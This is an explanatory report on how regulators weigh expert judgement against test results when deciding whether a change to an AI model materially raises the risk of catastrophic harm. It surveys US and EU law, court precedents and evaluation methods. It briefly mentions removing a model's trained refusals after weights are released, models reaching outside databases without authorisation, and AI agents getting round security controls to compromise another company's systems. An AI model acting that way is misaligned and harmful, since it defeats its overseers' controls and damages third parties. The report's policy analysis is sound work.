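# Expert judgement and measured evidence in deciding whether an AI change raises the risk of harm

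## What is being decided, and what are the two kinds of input?

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing software to explaining laboratory methods. Developers change them constantly. They release new models, train old ones further, connect them to new tools or open them to more users, and each of these changes can alter how much harm people do with them. Governments have begun to ask for a risk assessment before such a change takes effect. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice assess risk before they release a new model of the most capable class and again before a significant update. Whoever reads the assessment then has to decide whether the change raises the risk of serious harm enough to matter.

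The answer comes partly from tests and trials and partly from specialists' beliefs about things nobody has measured. Much of the difficulty is in combining the two.

### The decision as a comparison

The decision is a subtraction, with a threshold at the end of it:

risk with the change − risk without the change ≥ threshold

*Risk* here has its engineering meaning, the probability that a harm occurs combined with its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) take this definition from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost $1 billion is a risk of $10 million a year, and where several accidents are possible, their products are added together. But multiplying can hide important differences.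 A 50% chance of two deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both equal one expected death, yet few regulators would treat them alike. It is therefore safer to report the scenario, its probability and its severity separately, even when they are also combined into a single figure.

The *baseline* is the risk over the same coming months if this one change never happened, not the risk on the day before it. Criminals would still have search engines, last year's models and whatever rival developers release in the meantime. Nobody can observe that world, so the baseline is always an estimate.

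Analysts also measure added risk against different baselines. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues model AI-assisted cyberattacks. They start from a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI, and call the risk that AI adds marginal risk. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary federal guidelines, marginal risk means the additional or novel misuse risk that a particular model introduces. A regulator reviewing a modified model will probably compare it with the version it replaces, or with rival models already on the market. There is a good argument for this, since stopping one more model prevents little harm if the same help is already cheap and easy to get. Kapoor and colleagues built the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation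 Models* (2024) around marginal risk, but they add that the framework alone cannot settle a release decision because it has no way of weighing the risk against the benefits.

If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, each increase looks modest, but the risk ends at about 2.6 times where it began. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns about this kind of gradual increase, especially for models that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. It seems sensible to keep two baselines, using the previous version to judge each change and a fixed earlier date to track the total increase.

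A *capability gain* is an improvement in what a model can do, compared with an earlier model or version. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Either can occur without the other. A model that gets much better at answering questions a textbook already answers well has a capability gain but gives no uplift. A model that has not improved gives uplift to people who have just gained access to it.

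A *material increase* is a rise over the baseline large enough to matter under the law or rule that the regulator applies. How large that is depends on how much risk a society will accept. Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave that choice to policymakers, who cannot make it by measurement alone.

### Which changes raise the question

A new model obviously calls for a new assessment, but smaller changes can matter as much. This is because developers now get a growing share of their improvements from work done after a model's initial training (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They refine the model for particular tasks or let it compute for longer before it answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes after which a developer should test again instead of relying on the old assessment: new training data, new methods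 of later training, a different architecture, added tools or agent abilities (the power to carry out a series of actions with little supervision), and a new way of releasing the model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar list that includes new features and new options for customers to train the model themselves. Removing a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, also calls for a new assessment, even though the underlying model stays the same.

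A model can pass one regulatory review and fail the next without gaining any ability, if its developer changes how it is released. For example, a model that is fairly good at finding flaws in software might run on its developer's own servers, with customers reaching it over the internet. The developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, so a regulator may reasonably let the model pass. Six months later the developer wants to publish the weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. A professional team can remove the model's trained refusals and post the altered copy, as Tse and colleagues point out, and ordinary users can then run it without any skill of their own.

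### From capability to harm

This is possible because a capability is only a source of risk. Touzet and colleagues stress this point, as does *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists. Several steps lie between a test score and an injured person.

| Link | What the regulator needs to know | Usual input |
|---|---|---|
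| Ability | Can the model do the task on a test? | Measurement |
| Help | Do real people do the task better with the model than with their other tools? | Measurement if someone has run a trial, otherwise judgement |
| Attempt | How many people will try to cause the harm, and how often? | Judgement, with some support from crime and intelligence records |
| Success | How many attempts get through every remaining step, against people trying to stop them? | Mostly judgement, though a simulation can test single steps |
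| Damage | What does a success cost in lives or money? | Records for common harms, judgement for rare ones |

Confidence drops quickly at the later steps. Even the step from a model's ability to the help it gives is uncertain, because pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". Testing a model does not show how many people want to do harm with it. Whether an attack would succeed is also hard to judge. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a realistic rehearsal may be too dangerous or plainly unethical, and that serious harm often needs equipment, materials and a means of delivery, which a model does not provide. Incident records help in estimating damage, but Jackson and colleagues report that estimates vary a good deal between sources, and that the usual databases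 of software flaws do not record whether AI played a part.

A *risk model* breaks a harm into a chain of steps, gives each step a probability or a quantity, and calculates the total from these. In the cyber models that apply the method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray and colleagues, 2025), the main quantities are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each step, and the damage from a successful attack.

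Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each try a certain attack twice a year. The attack has four steps, each of which works half the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $4 million. One attempt in sixteen succeeds, so the baseline loss from the 100 attempts is $25 million a year. Now a new model raises the chance of success at one step from 50% to 80%. One attempt in ten succeeds, and the yearly loss rises by $15 million to $40 million. If the developer then publishes the model's weights and the number of groups doubles, the yearly loss is $80 million, which is $55 million above the baseline. If the threshold is an increase of $30 million, the model passes as an online service but fails as a download, even though its test score is the same in both cases.

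The same calculation shows why how impressive a test result looks can be a poor guide to how much the risk has risen. If the model had helped with a step that already succeeded 95% of the time, even perfect help would have raised the yearly loss by only about 5%. Raising the success rate of all four steps from 50% to 60% would have more than doubled the loss, a bigger increase than the one from the large improvement at a single step. Jackson and colleagues expect a model that helps with one part of an attack to help with the others as well, so an assessor who tests one step and assumes the others are unchanged may miss most of the increase.

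### Measured evidence and expert judgement

*Measured evidence* means test results, trial results and incident records that other people can check without relying on anyone's opinion of the risk. *Expert judgement* is what specialists believe about a quantity or event that nobody has measured directly, or that nobody can. In the invented example, the 80% could have come from a trial, but the doubling in the number of groups could only be a judgement at the time of the decision. The doubling changed the final figure more than the 80% did.

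People use the phrase "expert judgement" for practices that vary widely in quality. The least rigorous is casual opinion, such as a respected researcher telling a journalist that a model is too dangerous to release. The researcher may be right, but the remark doesn't specify a harm, a period or a probability, so a regulator cannot use it in the calculation and nobody can check its accuracy later.

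Committee advice is more careful. A group of specialists reads the evidence, argues about it and agrees on a text. More than 100 experts worked in roughly this way on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The FRONTIER Act would set up expert panels to advise on licences for the organisations that assess developers. Committees are good at sorting strong evidence from weak, but less good at conveying how far their members disagree, because agreed wording tends to hide it. They also often don't give numbers.

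*Structured elicitation* is a fixed procedure for collecting numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from several experts and combining them. The organisers ask a precise question, such as "If a model can solve this set of hacking exercises, what is the chance that a group of five skilled criminals gets past this step of the attack?" Murray and colleagues use experts in this way to turn test results into the probabilities used in a risk model. Touzet and colleagues recommend training the experts in giving probabilities, choosing a varied panel, and following a formal protocol such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The process is slow and expensive, and Jackson and colleagues add that few people know both the field of harm and how AI systems work in practice. The resulting number may still be wrong,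 but a regulator can see which question the experts answered and how much their answers differed.

The two kinds of input overlap, because producing measured evidence requires judgement. In a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, someone has to choose the task, how long participants have, and what score counts as success. They also have to decide whether a novice is a first-year student or a biology graduate, and whether the comparison group gets a search engine or last year's model. Any of these choices can change the result, and each depends on a view about who is likely to cause harm and how. Analysing the data requires more assumptions. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an analyst who treats a hundred failed phishing attempts as independent when the attackers have been learning from each failure, and who therefore underestimates the risk of an eventual breach.

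Expert judgement also depends on measurement. According to Jackson and colleagues, experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from. They see the growing use of expert elicitation as partly a way to make up for weak tests, and warn that relying on it heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective opinion.

The two kinds of input still differ in what outsiders can check. A second laboratory can repeat the trial and find out whether it gets the 80% again, whatever its staff think about the danger, but it can't check a belief about how many criminal groups will appear next year this way. The distinction therefore applies more clearly to single numbers than to whole documents or methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harms,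 because the science of testing AI is still immature. That is a fair way to use the word in making policy, but a simulation contains both kinds of input. Anyone with the code can run it again, though some of the figures that go into it may only be somebody's estimates.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly, and evidence about their effects comes in slowly, so it is hard for a regulator to avoid relying on judgement by waiting for measurements. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work or that cause harm themselves, but one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the *evidence dilemma*.

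*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) restated the problem. By then some of the evidence was available, because models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had got into outside databases without authorisation. The report treats SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, as an attempt to ease the dilemma by getting developers to disclose evidence that later rules can use.

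For the rarest and worst harms, waiting for evidence may produce none, or produce it only after the harm has happened. Analysts normally check a risk model against what later happened, as insurers check flood models against floods. Jackson and colleagues observe that nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe that has not occurred, and that the model is meant to help prevent it.

How much a regulator loses by acting on little evidence also depends on the change. If incident reports show that an online service is causing harm, its developer can quickly withdraw it, so the regulator can allow it for a time and learn from the results. Published model weights cannot be withdrawn, so the regulator has to decide without a trial period, using existing measurements and relying on expert judgement for whatever they do not cover.

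## What must a regulator show in law before it acts?

A regulator that relies on expert judgement where measurements are lacking must still defend its decision. How much it must prove depends on the law it applies and on how closely judges check its reasoning. In December 2026, the European Union had wide powers over general-purpose models. California and New York required developers to assess and report risks, but neither state's law let an official stop a release because the model was too dangerous. A detailed US federal bill proposed such a power but had not become law.

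### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law in late 2025, define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the text of SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user in the incident.

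Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" has a numerical threshold. In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected that it could happen, and a specialist's warning can establish that without any test result. An earlier text of the RAISE Act would have set a stricter test, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, but lawmakers dropped the phrase. A 2% yearly chance of a disaster could meet the new test, but if "probable" means more likely than not, it could never have met the old one, however good the evidence for the 2%.

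The $1 billion in damage must also come from a "single incident". In the invented example of the 50 criminal groups, each successful attack cost $4 million. However many more attacks a new model made possible, the increase would fall outside both laws unless one attack could do damage on the scale of $1 billion.

Both laws also exclude risk from information that people can already find, in much the same form, in a source "other than a foundation model" (the statutes' term for a general-purpose model). A developer can therefore point to textbooks and search engines, but not to a rival's chatbot that already gives the same help. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, repeats this exclusion, but its clause on weapons covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a free rival model is publicly available. A trial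 that finds uplift over a comparison group without last year's models might then count as evidence of catastrophic risk in California but not under the federal bill.

Gluck notes that neither state law requires any particular test. A large developer publishes a framework with its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them and publishes a summary of the results. It may base those assessments on a laboratory trial or the opinion of its staff. The state's lawyers can seek penalties if the developer fails to follow its framework, but the laws give them no standard for arguing that the evidence was too weak.

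The definitions also affect which incidents developers must report, and so how much measured evidence reaches the government. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of AI agents got round security controls and compromised another company's systems. It is unclear whether that attack or any other incident of the past year met the threshold for a report, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of a new California bill by the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from the companies' voluntary disclosures. The FRONTIER Act leaves out the injury condition and would give developers 72 hours to report.

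### When a change calls for a new assessment

SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely let the developer decide when it has modified a model enough to need new disclosures, but its framework has to explain how it makes that decision. The FRONTIER Act would give the government a role in the decision. It defines a *substantial modification* as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed "that necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing the weights is one example.

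The definition of a substantial change is circular. A developer must report its assessment of a change if the change is substantial, and a change is substantial if it calls for an assessment. Section 3(d) is meant to fix this by giving the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, which would be a new post, 180 days from enactment to take public comment and write criteria. The criteria could be measurable, such as a set rise in the score on a named test, or they could call for a judgement about whether the change affects risk. A developer could apply a measurable rule to every update without the argument that a judgement would invite each time.

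The definition has another gap, because it refers only to how a model is deployed, not how it is trained. A developer could train a model further, offer it through the same service, and say that the deployment has not changed. The Under Secretary could answer that the result is a new model, which needs a report anyway, but the bill doesn't say when further training makes a model new.

The European Union settles part of this question with a number. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally becomes a *provider*, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that can't find out the original figure instead uses a third of the legal threshold for the model's class,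 which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model in the highest-risk class.

Applying this rule requires no judgement about danger, and anyone with the computing records can check whether a modification meets it. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. A team can remove a model's trained refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computing power, making the model much more useful to criminals while staying far below the threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

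Developers that have signed the voluntary Code of Practice face a different rule when they change their own models. They give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a serious incident with a similar model, and advances in testing that cast doubt on the earlier results. If developers make the change deliberately, they must finish the whole assessment before they release the changed model. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

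Reasonable grounds can exist before anyone has measured anything. If outside researchers show that a standard test misses an ability that a better method reveals, the developer has to reopen its assessment even though its own model has not changed. The Code also allows judgement in the new assessment. It lists expert panels and forecasting among the ways to gather information, and it lets developers estimate risks in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as in numbers.

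The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, or only negligibly higher. The developer must also have no reason to expect new ways for the model to cause harm, and must know of no difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk. Benchmark scores can show that a model fails to qualify, but the developer needs judgement to establish the other two conditions.

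### Emergency orders in the United States

The FRONTIER Act provides for specialists' opinions in two places, one of which is routine supervision. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed evaluator that is independent of the AI industry. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Nobody can measure those probabilities directly, so the evaluator would give its "professional judgment" on whether the developer's corrections are adequate.

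Under the bill, an evaluator applying for a licence has to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use, and can lose its licence if advances in technology make them obsolete. Expert panels advise on these licences but have no part in deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*, meaning one that is "present or impending". Such an order can take two forms, which have very different requirements.

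| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination | A written finding, with its factual basis and main reasons |
| Technical assessment | Not needed | Needed only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding |
| Length | At most 45 days | 90 days, renewable after a new finding on current facts |
| Challenge | A hearing at the department, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" | A federal court, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or capricious |

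A provisional order could therefore rest almost wholly on judgement. Suppose an evaluator refers a model to the Secretary because the evaluator's specialists think terrorists could use the model to make a pathogen more dangerous, but nobody has run a trial. The Secretary could restrict the model at once, without hearing from the developer if the danger is too imminent to allow a hearing first. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. Before a final order, a court could review the provisional one only on a constitutional claim.

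The bill does not define "adequate evidence". The phrase has a meaning in federal contracting, where officials can suspend a company from government work on adequate evidence of misconduct. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission took place, which is less than proof that it probably did. If judges applied that meaning to the bill, a well-reasoned expert opinion could be enough. But the contracting rule is about a company's past conduct, and a belief about what criminals might do with a model is harder to support.

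The rule on technical assessments gives the department a reason not to publish its methods. Once the Secretary publishes methods for assessing a danger, every final finding that they bear on must include an assessment using them. If the Secretary publishes none, the Secretary can make a final finding on written reasons alone, although an order with no technical assessment behind it might be harder to defend later.

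Time also limits what the Secretary can learn. A careful trial with human participants may take months, while a provisional order lasts 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another one against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The Secretary would therefore have to base the final finding on existing evidence, tests that take a few weeks, and judgement for the rest. A final order needs a new finding every 90 days, so evidence from a trial that starts when the order takes effect could replace some of the original judgement at the first or second renewal.

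None of this was law in December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill with five cosponsors on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. On December 8, White wrote in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Congress seemed unable to compromise on the subject. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

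Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had meanwhile circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that, under this draft, evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by first showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to act on judgement than under the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Federal courts normally admit expert testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, so the government's specialists would probably have to explain how they arrived at their probabilities before the judge gave them any weight.

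California's legislators introduced two further bills on December 7, 2026, for debate in 2027. AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, and would place evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers. It would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). In *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that AB 1 treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. There is no incident record for that risk, so assessing it would depend heavily on judgement. SB 27 would allow the same office to limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research. Developers would report monthly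 on how they divide their computing power, and others would verify the reports. The office would be regulating a measured quantity, but it would still have to judge how much computing power is too much.

### From suspicion to restriction in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires more evidence as the Commission's measures become more severe. Under Article 51, it first identifies general-purpose models "with systemic risk", to which extra duties apply. The Act presumes that a model has the abilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold after considering the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, the results of tests, the model's reach among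 businesses, and the number of registered users.

Most of these are quantities that someone can count or test. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the Union have access to it. None of them measures harm, though. When the Commission adds a model to the class, it judges that something of this size, ability and reach could do serious damage. The list mainly ensures that the Commission has considered the facts anyone can check.

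Independent experts can start the process. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) creates a scientific panel of at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and may not be employees or contractors of an AI provider. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. This is a low standard that requires no test result, but the panel must still identify a concrete risk and set out the facts and its reasons.

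The panel can send an alert only if a majority of its members vote for it, which means 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. A vote is a crude way to report a judgement about risk. If 31 members think a model is harmless and 29 put the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 5%, the panel sends no alert, although many regulators would want to know about the 29. If 31 members put the chance at 5% and 29 think the model is harmless, the AI Office receives an alert that need not state anyone's probability or how the members split. The panel can adopt more specific procedures, so it could collect numerical estimates before it votes. Only a third of the members need to agree before the panel asks the AI Office to obtain documents from a provider, so a worried minority can at least look for better evidence.

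The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, then either pursues it or closes it. It does not have to follow the panel. If it pursues the alert, it can demand information from the provider. Article 92 also lets it follow up the experts' suspicion with measurements, either by testing the model itself or by appointing independent experts, who can include panel members, to test it.

The Commission needs stronger grounds when it wants the provider to change something. Article 93 lets it request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. So the Commission needs an evaluation of the model as well as the panel's opinion. The same article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", without repeating the requirement of serious and substantiated concern.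 It would be strange if the more drastic step needed less evidence. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, and the Commission would probably find it hard to show that a recall was proportionate if it had acted on an alert without evaluating the model.

### How American courts review a finding

Under the arbitrary-or-capricious test, which the FRONTIER Act borrows from general administrative law, American judges check whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation. They do not normally decide for themselves whether a product is dangerous. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required a rational connection between the facts an agency finds and the choice it makes. It also held that an agency can't justify a decision merely by saying that the evidence is uncertain. The agency has to explain what evidence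 it has and why that evidence supports its decision.

*Ethyl Corp. v EPA* (1976) is the most encouraging precedent for a regulator with incomplete data. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, using a law that covered additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that danger means a risk of harm, and that an agency that has to wait for the harm cannot prevent it. No single study of lead was decisive, but the agency could draw conclusions from many inconclusive ones, from trends, and from projections based on imperfect data. The majority also accepted that a smaller probability can justify action when the harm would be greater.

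This helps a regulator who relies on judgement, but it does not permit guesswork. The agency had measurements of lead in air, dust and blood, and used judgement to connect them. An AI regulator could similarly connect the results of an uplift trial, intelligence about criminal groups and specialists' estimates of the remaining steps. The majority's acceptance of judgement also depended on reading the law as precautionary. The American AI texts can be read that way because they refer to a foreseeable *risk*, although the word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act weighs against that reading.

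Four years later, the Supreme Court set a minimum for what an agency must show in *Industrial Union Department v American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence of illness came mostly from much higher exposures. For the lower levels, it relied on a general policy that no amount of a carcinogen is safe, and it did not estimate how many cases the change would prevent. The Court struck the rule down. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, concluded that before tightening the limit, the agency had to find that the existing level more likely than not posed a *significant* risk.

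That standard applies to the statement that the risk is significant, and the harm itself can be quite unlikely. Stevens said that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, but that a one-in-a-billion chance clearly is not. If the law follows the Benzene reasoning, an AI regulator would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe is probably large enough to matter, not that a catastrophe will probably happen.

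The agency lost because it relied on a policy instead of estimating the risk. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it restricted every model with any gain in biological knowledge because it assumed no gain is safe. It would be in a much better position with a numerical estimate from experts, even one with wide uncertainty. Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he let agencies use cautious assumptions as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. A documented estimate from a varied group of specialists might meet that standard, though one adviser's hunch almost certainly would not.

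In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld, without dissent, a rule based on a prediction that nobody could test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment once sealed in a permanent store, though no such store existed. The Court held that judges should generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The commission's case was stronger because it had disclosed the uncertainty and had deliberately overstated releases elsewhere in the same calculation.

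In that case the Supreme Court deferred to a prediction of little harm. The same deference would benefit a regulator that allows an AI model because its experts expect little harm as much as one that restricts the model because its experts expect a lot. The Court relied on the principle again in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway line, so the principle is still good law.

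Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for government observers on their boats. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, but they still defer to agencies on facts and on policy choices that Congress has left to them.

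A court would therefore review a finding about an AI model in two ways. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce finds a 3% chance that a model will help someone kill more than 50 people within two years. The court would probably defer to the 3% figure if the record explains it. But whether 3% is a "material" risk, and whether two years away is "impending", are partly questions about what the words mean. Judges could answer those questions differently from the Secretary, and better experts would not prevent that. Congress can reduce the problem by telling an agency to define a term, which *Loper Bright* allows. The FRONTIER Act does this for "substantial modification" in section 3(d), but not for "material" or "imminent".

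The bill also doesn't say what a regulator must do when it disagrees with expert advice. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency has to explain any important difference between an air-quality standard it proposes and the recommendations of its scientific advisers. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v EPA* (2009), the appeals court in Washington sent back a limit on fine soot partly because the agency had not adequately explained why the limit was less strict than its advisers had recommended. The Secretary of Commerce would not have to give such an explanation before issuing an emergency order, since section 8 requires the Secretary to consult only the Under Secretary. An order that ignored strong contrary evidence from specialists could still fail the arbitrary-or-capricious test, but the developer would have to get that evidence into the record.

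### Departing from the experts in the European Union

The leading European case on this point is about antibiotics in animal feed. In 1998 Denmark banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Denmark feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance on to bacteria that infect people. The European Union's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence and concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council of the European Union banned it across the Union anyway. The manufacturer sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99, 2002) the Court of First Instance upheld the ban.

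The judges set a lower limit, much as the American justices had. An institution can act before the science is conclusive, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The data available at the time must adequately support the risk, even if they do not fully prove it. An AI regulator could probably rely on a panel's warning that cites test results, incidents and a plausible route to harm, but probably not on one supported only by the members' reputations. No court has yet decided whether probabilities from a structured elicitation count as scientific data. They would look stronger if the experts had started from measurements and recorded their reasons.

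The Council did not have to follow its committee's opinion. The judges reasoned that scientists have expertise but no democratic mandate, and that how much risk a society should accept is a political decision. But an institution that disregards its experts' opinion must explain why, and its reasons must be at a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of at least equal weight. The Council met this standard because it based its more cautious conclusion on much of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other scientific bodies.

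Applied to AI, the rule would let the Commission accept its scientific panel's estimate of a 1% chance of disaster and still restrict the model because it considers 1% too high, which is a judgement about how much risk to accept. If the Commission thinks the true figure is 10% or 0.01%, it is disagreeing about the science and needs evidence to match the panel's. The same rule would apply to a formal decision to leave a model alone after the panel had advised that it was dangerous. It is less clear whether the rule would cover closing an alert, because the implementing regulation does not require the AI Office to give the panel its reasons, and a court might not treat the closure as a decision that anyone can challenge.

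A companion case, *Alpharma v Council* (T-70/99, 2002), concerned another antibiotic, which the institutions had banned without obtaining the committee's opinion. The judges upheld that ban too, but held that institutions can skip expert advice in such a complex matter only in exceptional circumstances, and only if something else guarantees that the assessment is scientifically objective. The AI Act does not require the Commission to wait for an alert before it evaluates or restricts a model. If the Commission acts without the panel, a thorough evaluation under Article 92 would be the obvious way to guarantee that objectivity.

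## What can measurements show about a change in risk?

Under any of these laws, a regulator will find a decision easier to defend if the reasoning starts from a measurement. The five kinds available, from furthest to closest to actual harm, are question-and-answer tests, simulated tasks, red-teaming (in which specialists try to misuse a model), trials that compare people with and without a model, and incident records. The kinds closer to harm generally cost more and take longer, so a regulator making a decision usually has plenty of test scores, perhaps one trial of an older model, and few relevant incident records. Most of the published trials are about biology, where a single misuse could kill a great many people.

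### Question-and-answer tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. A developer can run one on each new version of a model in a few hours, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus laboratories, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking exactly the true ones. If there are six statements, a random guess is right one time in 64. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

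A score like that shows that the model has knowledge that used to be scarce, but not that a beginner could use it. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and had already picked out the relevant facts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a beginner with a failed experiment may not know what to ask, or may not notice that the model's answer is wrong.

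Scores also have no fixed relation to harm. If a new model answers 60% of the questions correctly and the old one answered 40%, the new one is very probably better at virology. But a regulator can't work out from the scores whether the number of people who could cause an outbreak has risen by 1% or by 500%, so someone has to judge how large the increase is.

### Simulated tasks and red-teaming

In a simulated task, the model does a piece of work, such as breaking into a practice computer network, instead of answering a question about it. In November 2026 OpenAI published 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier benchmarks rely on charts and images that were selected for scientific papers and may be less ambiguous than everyday results.

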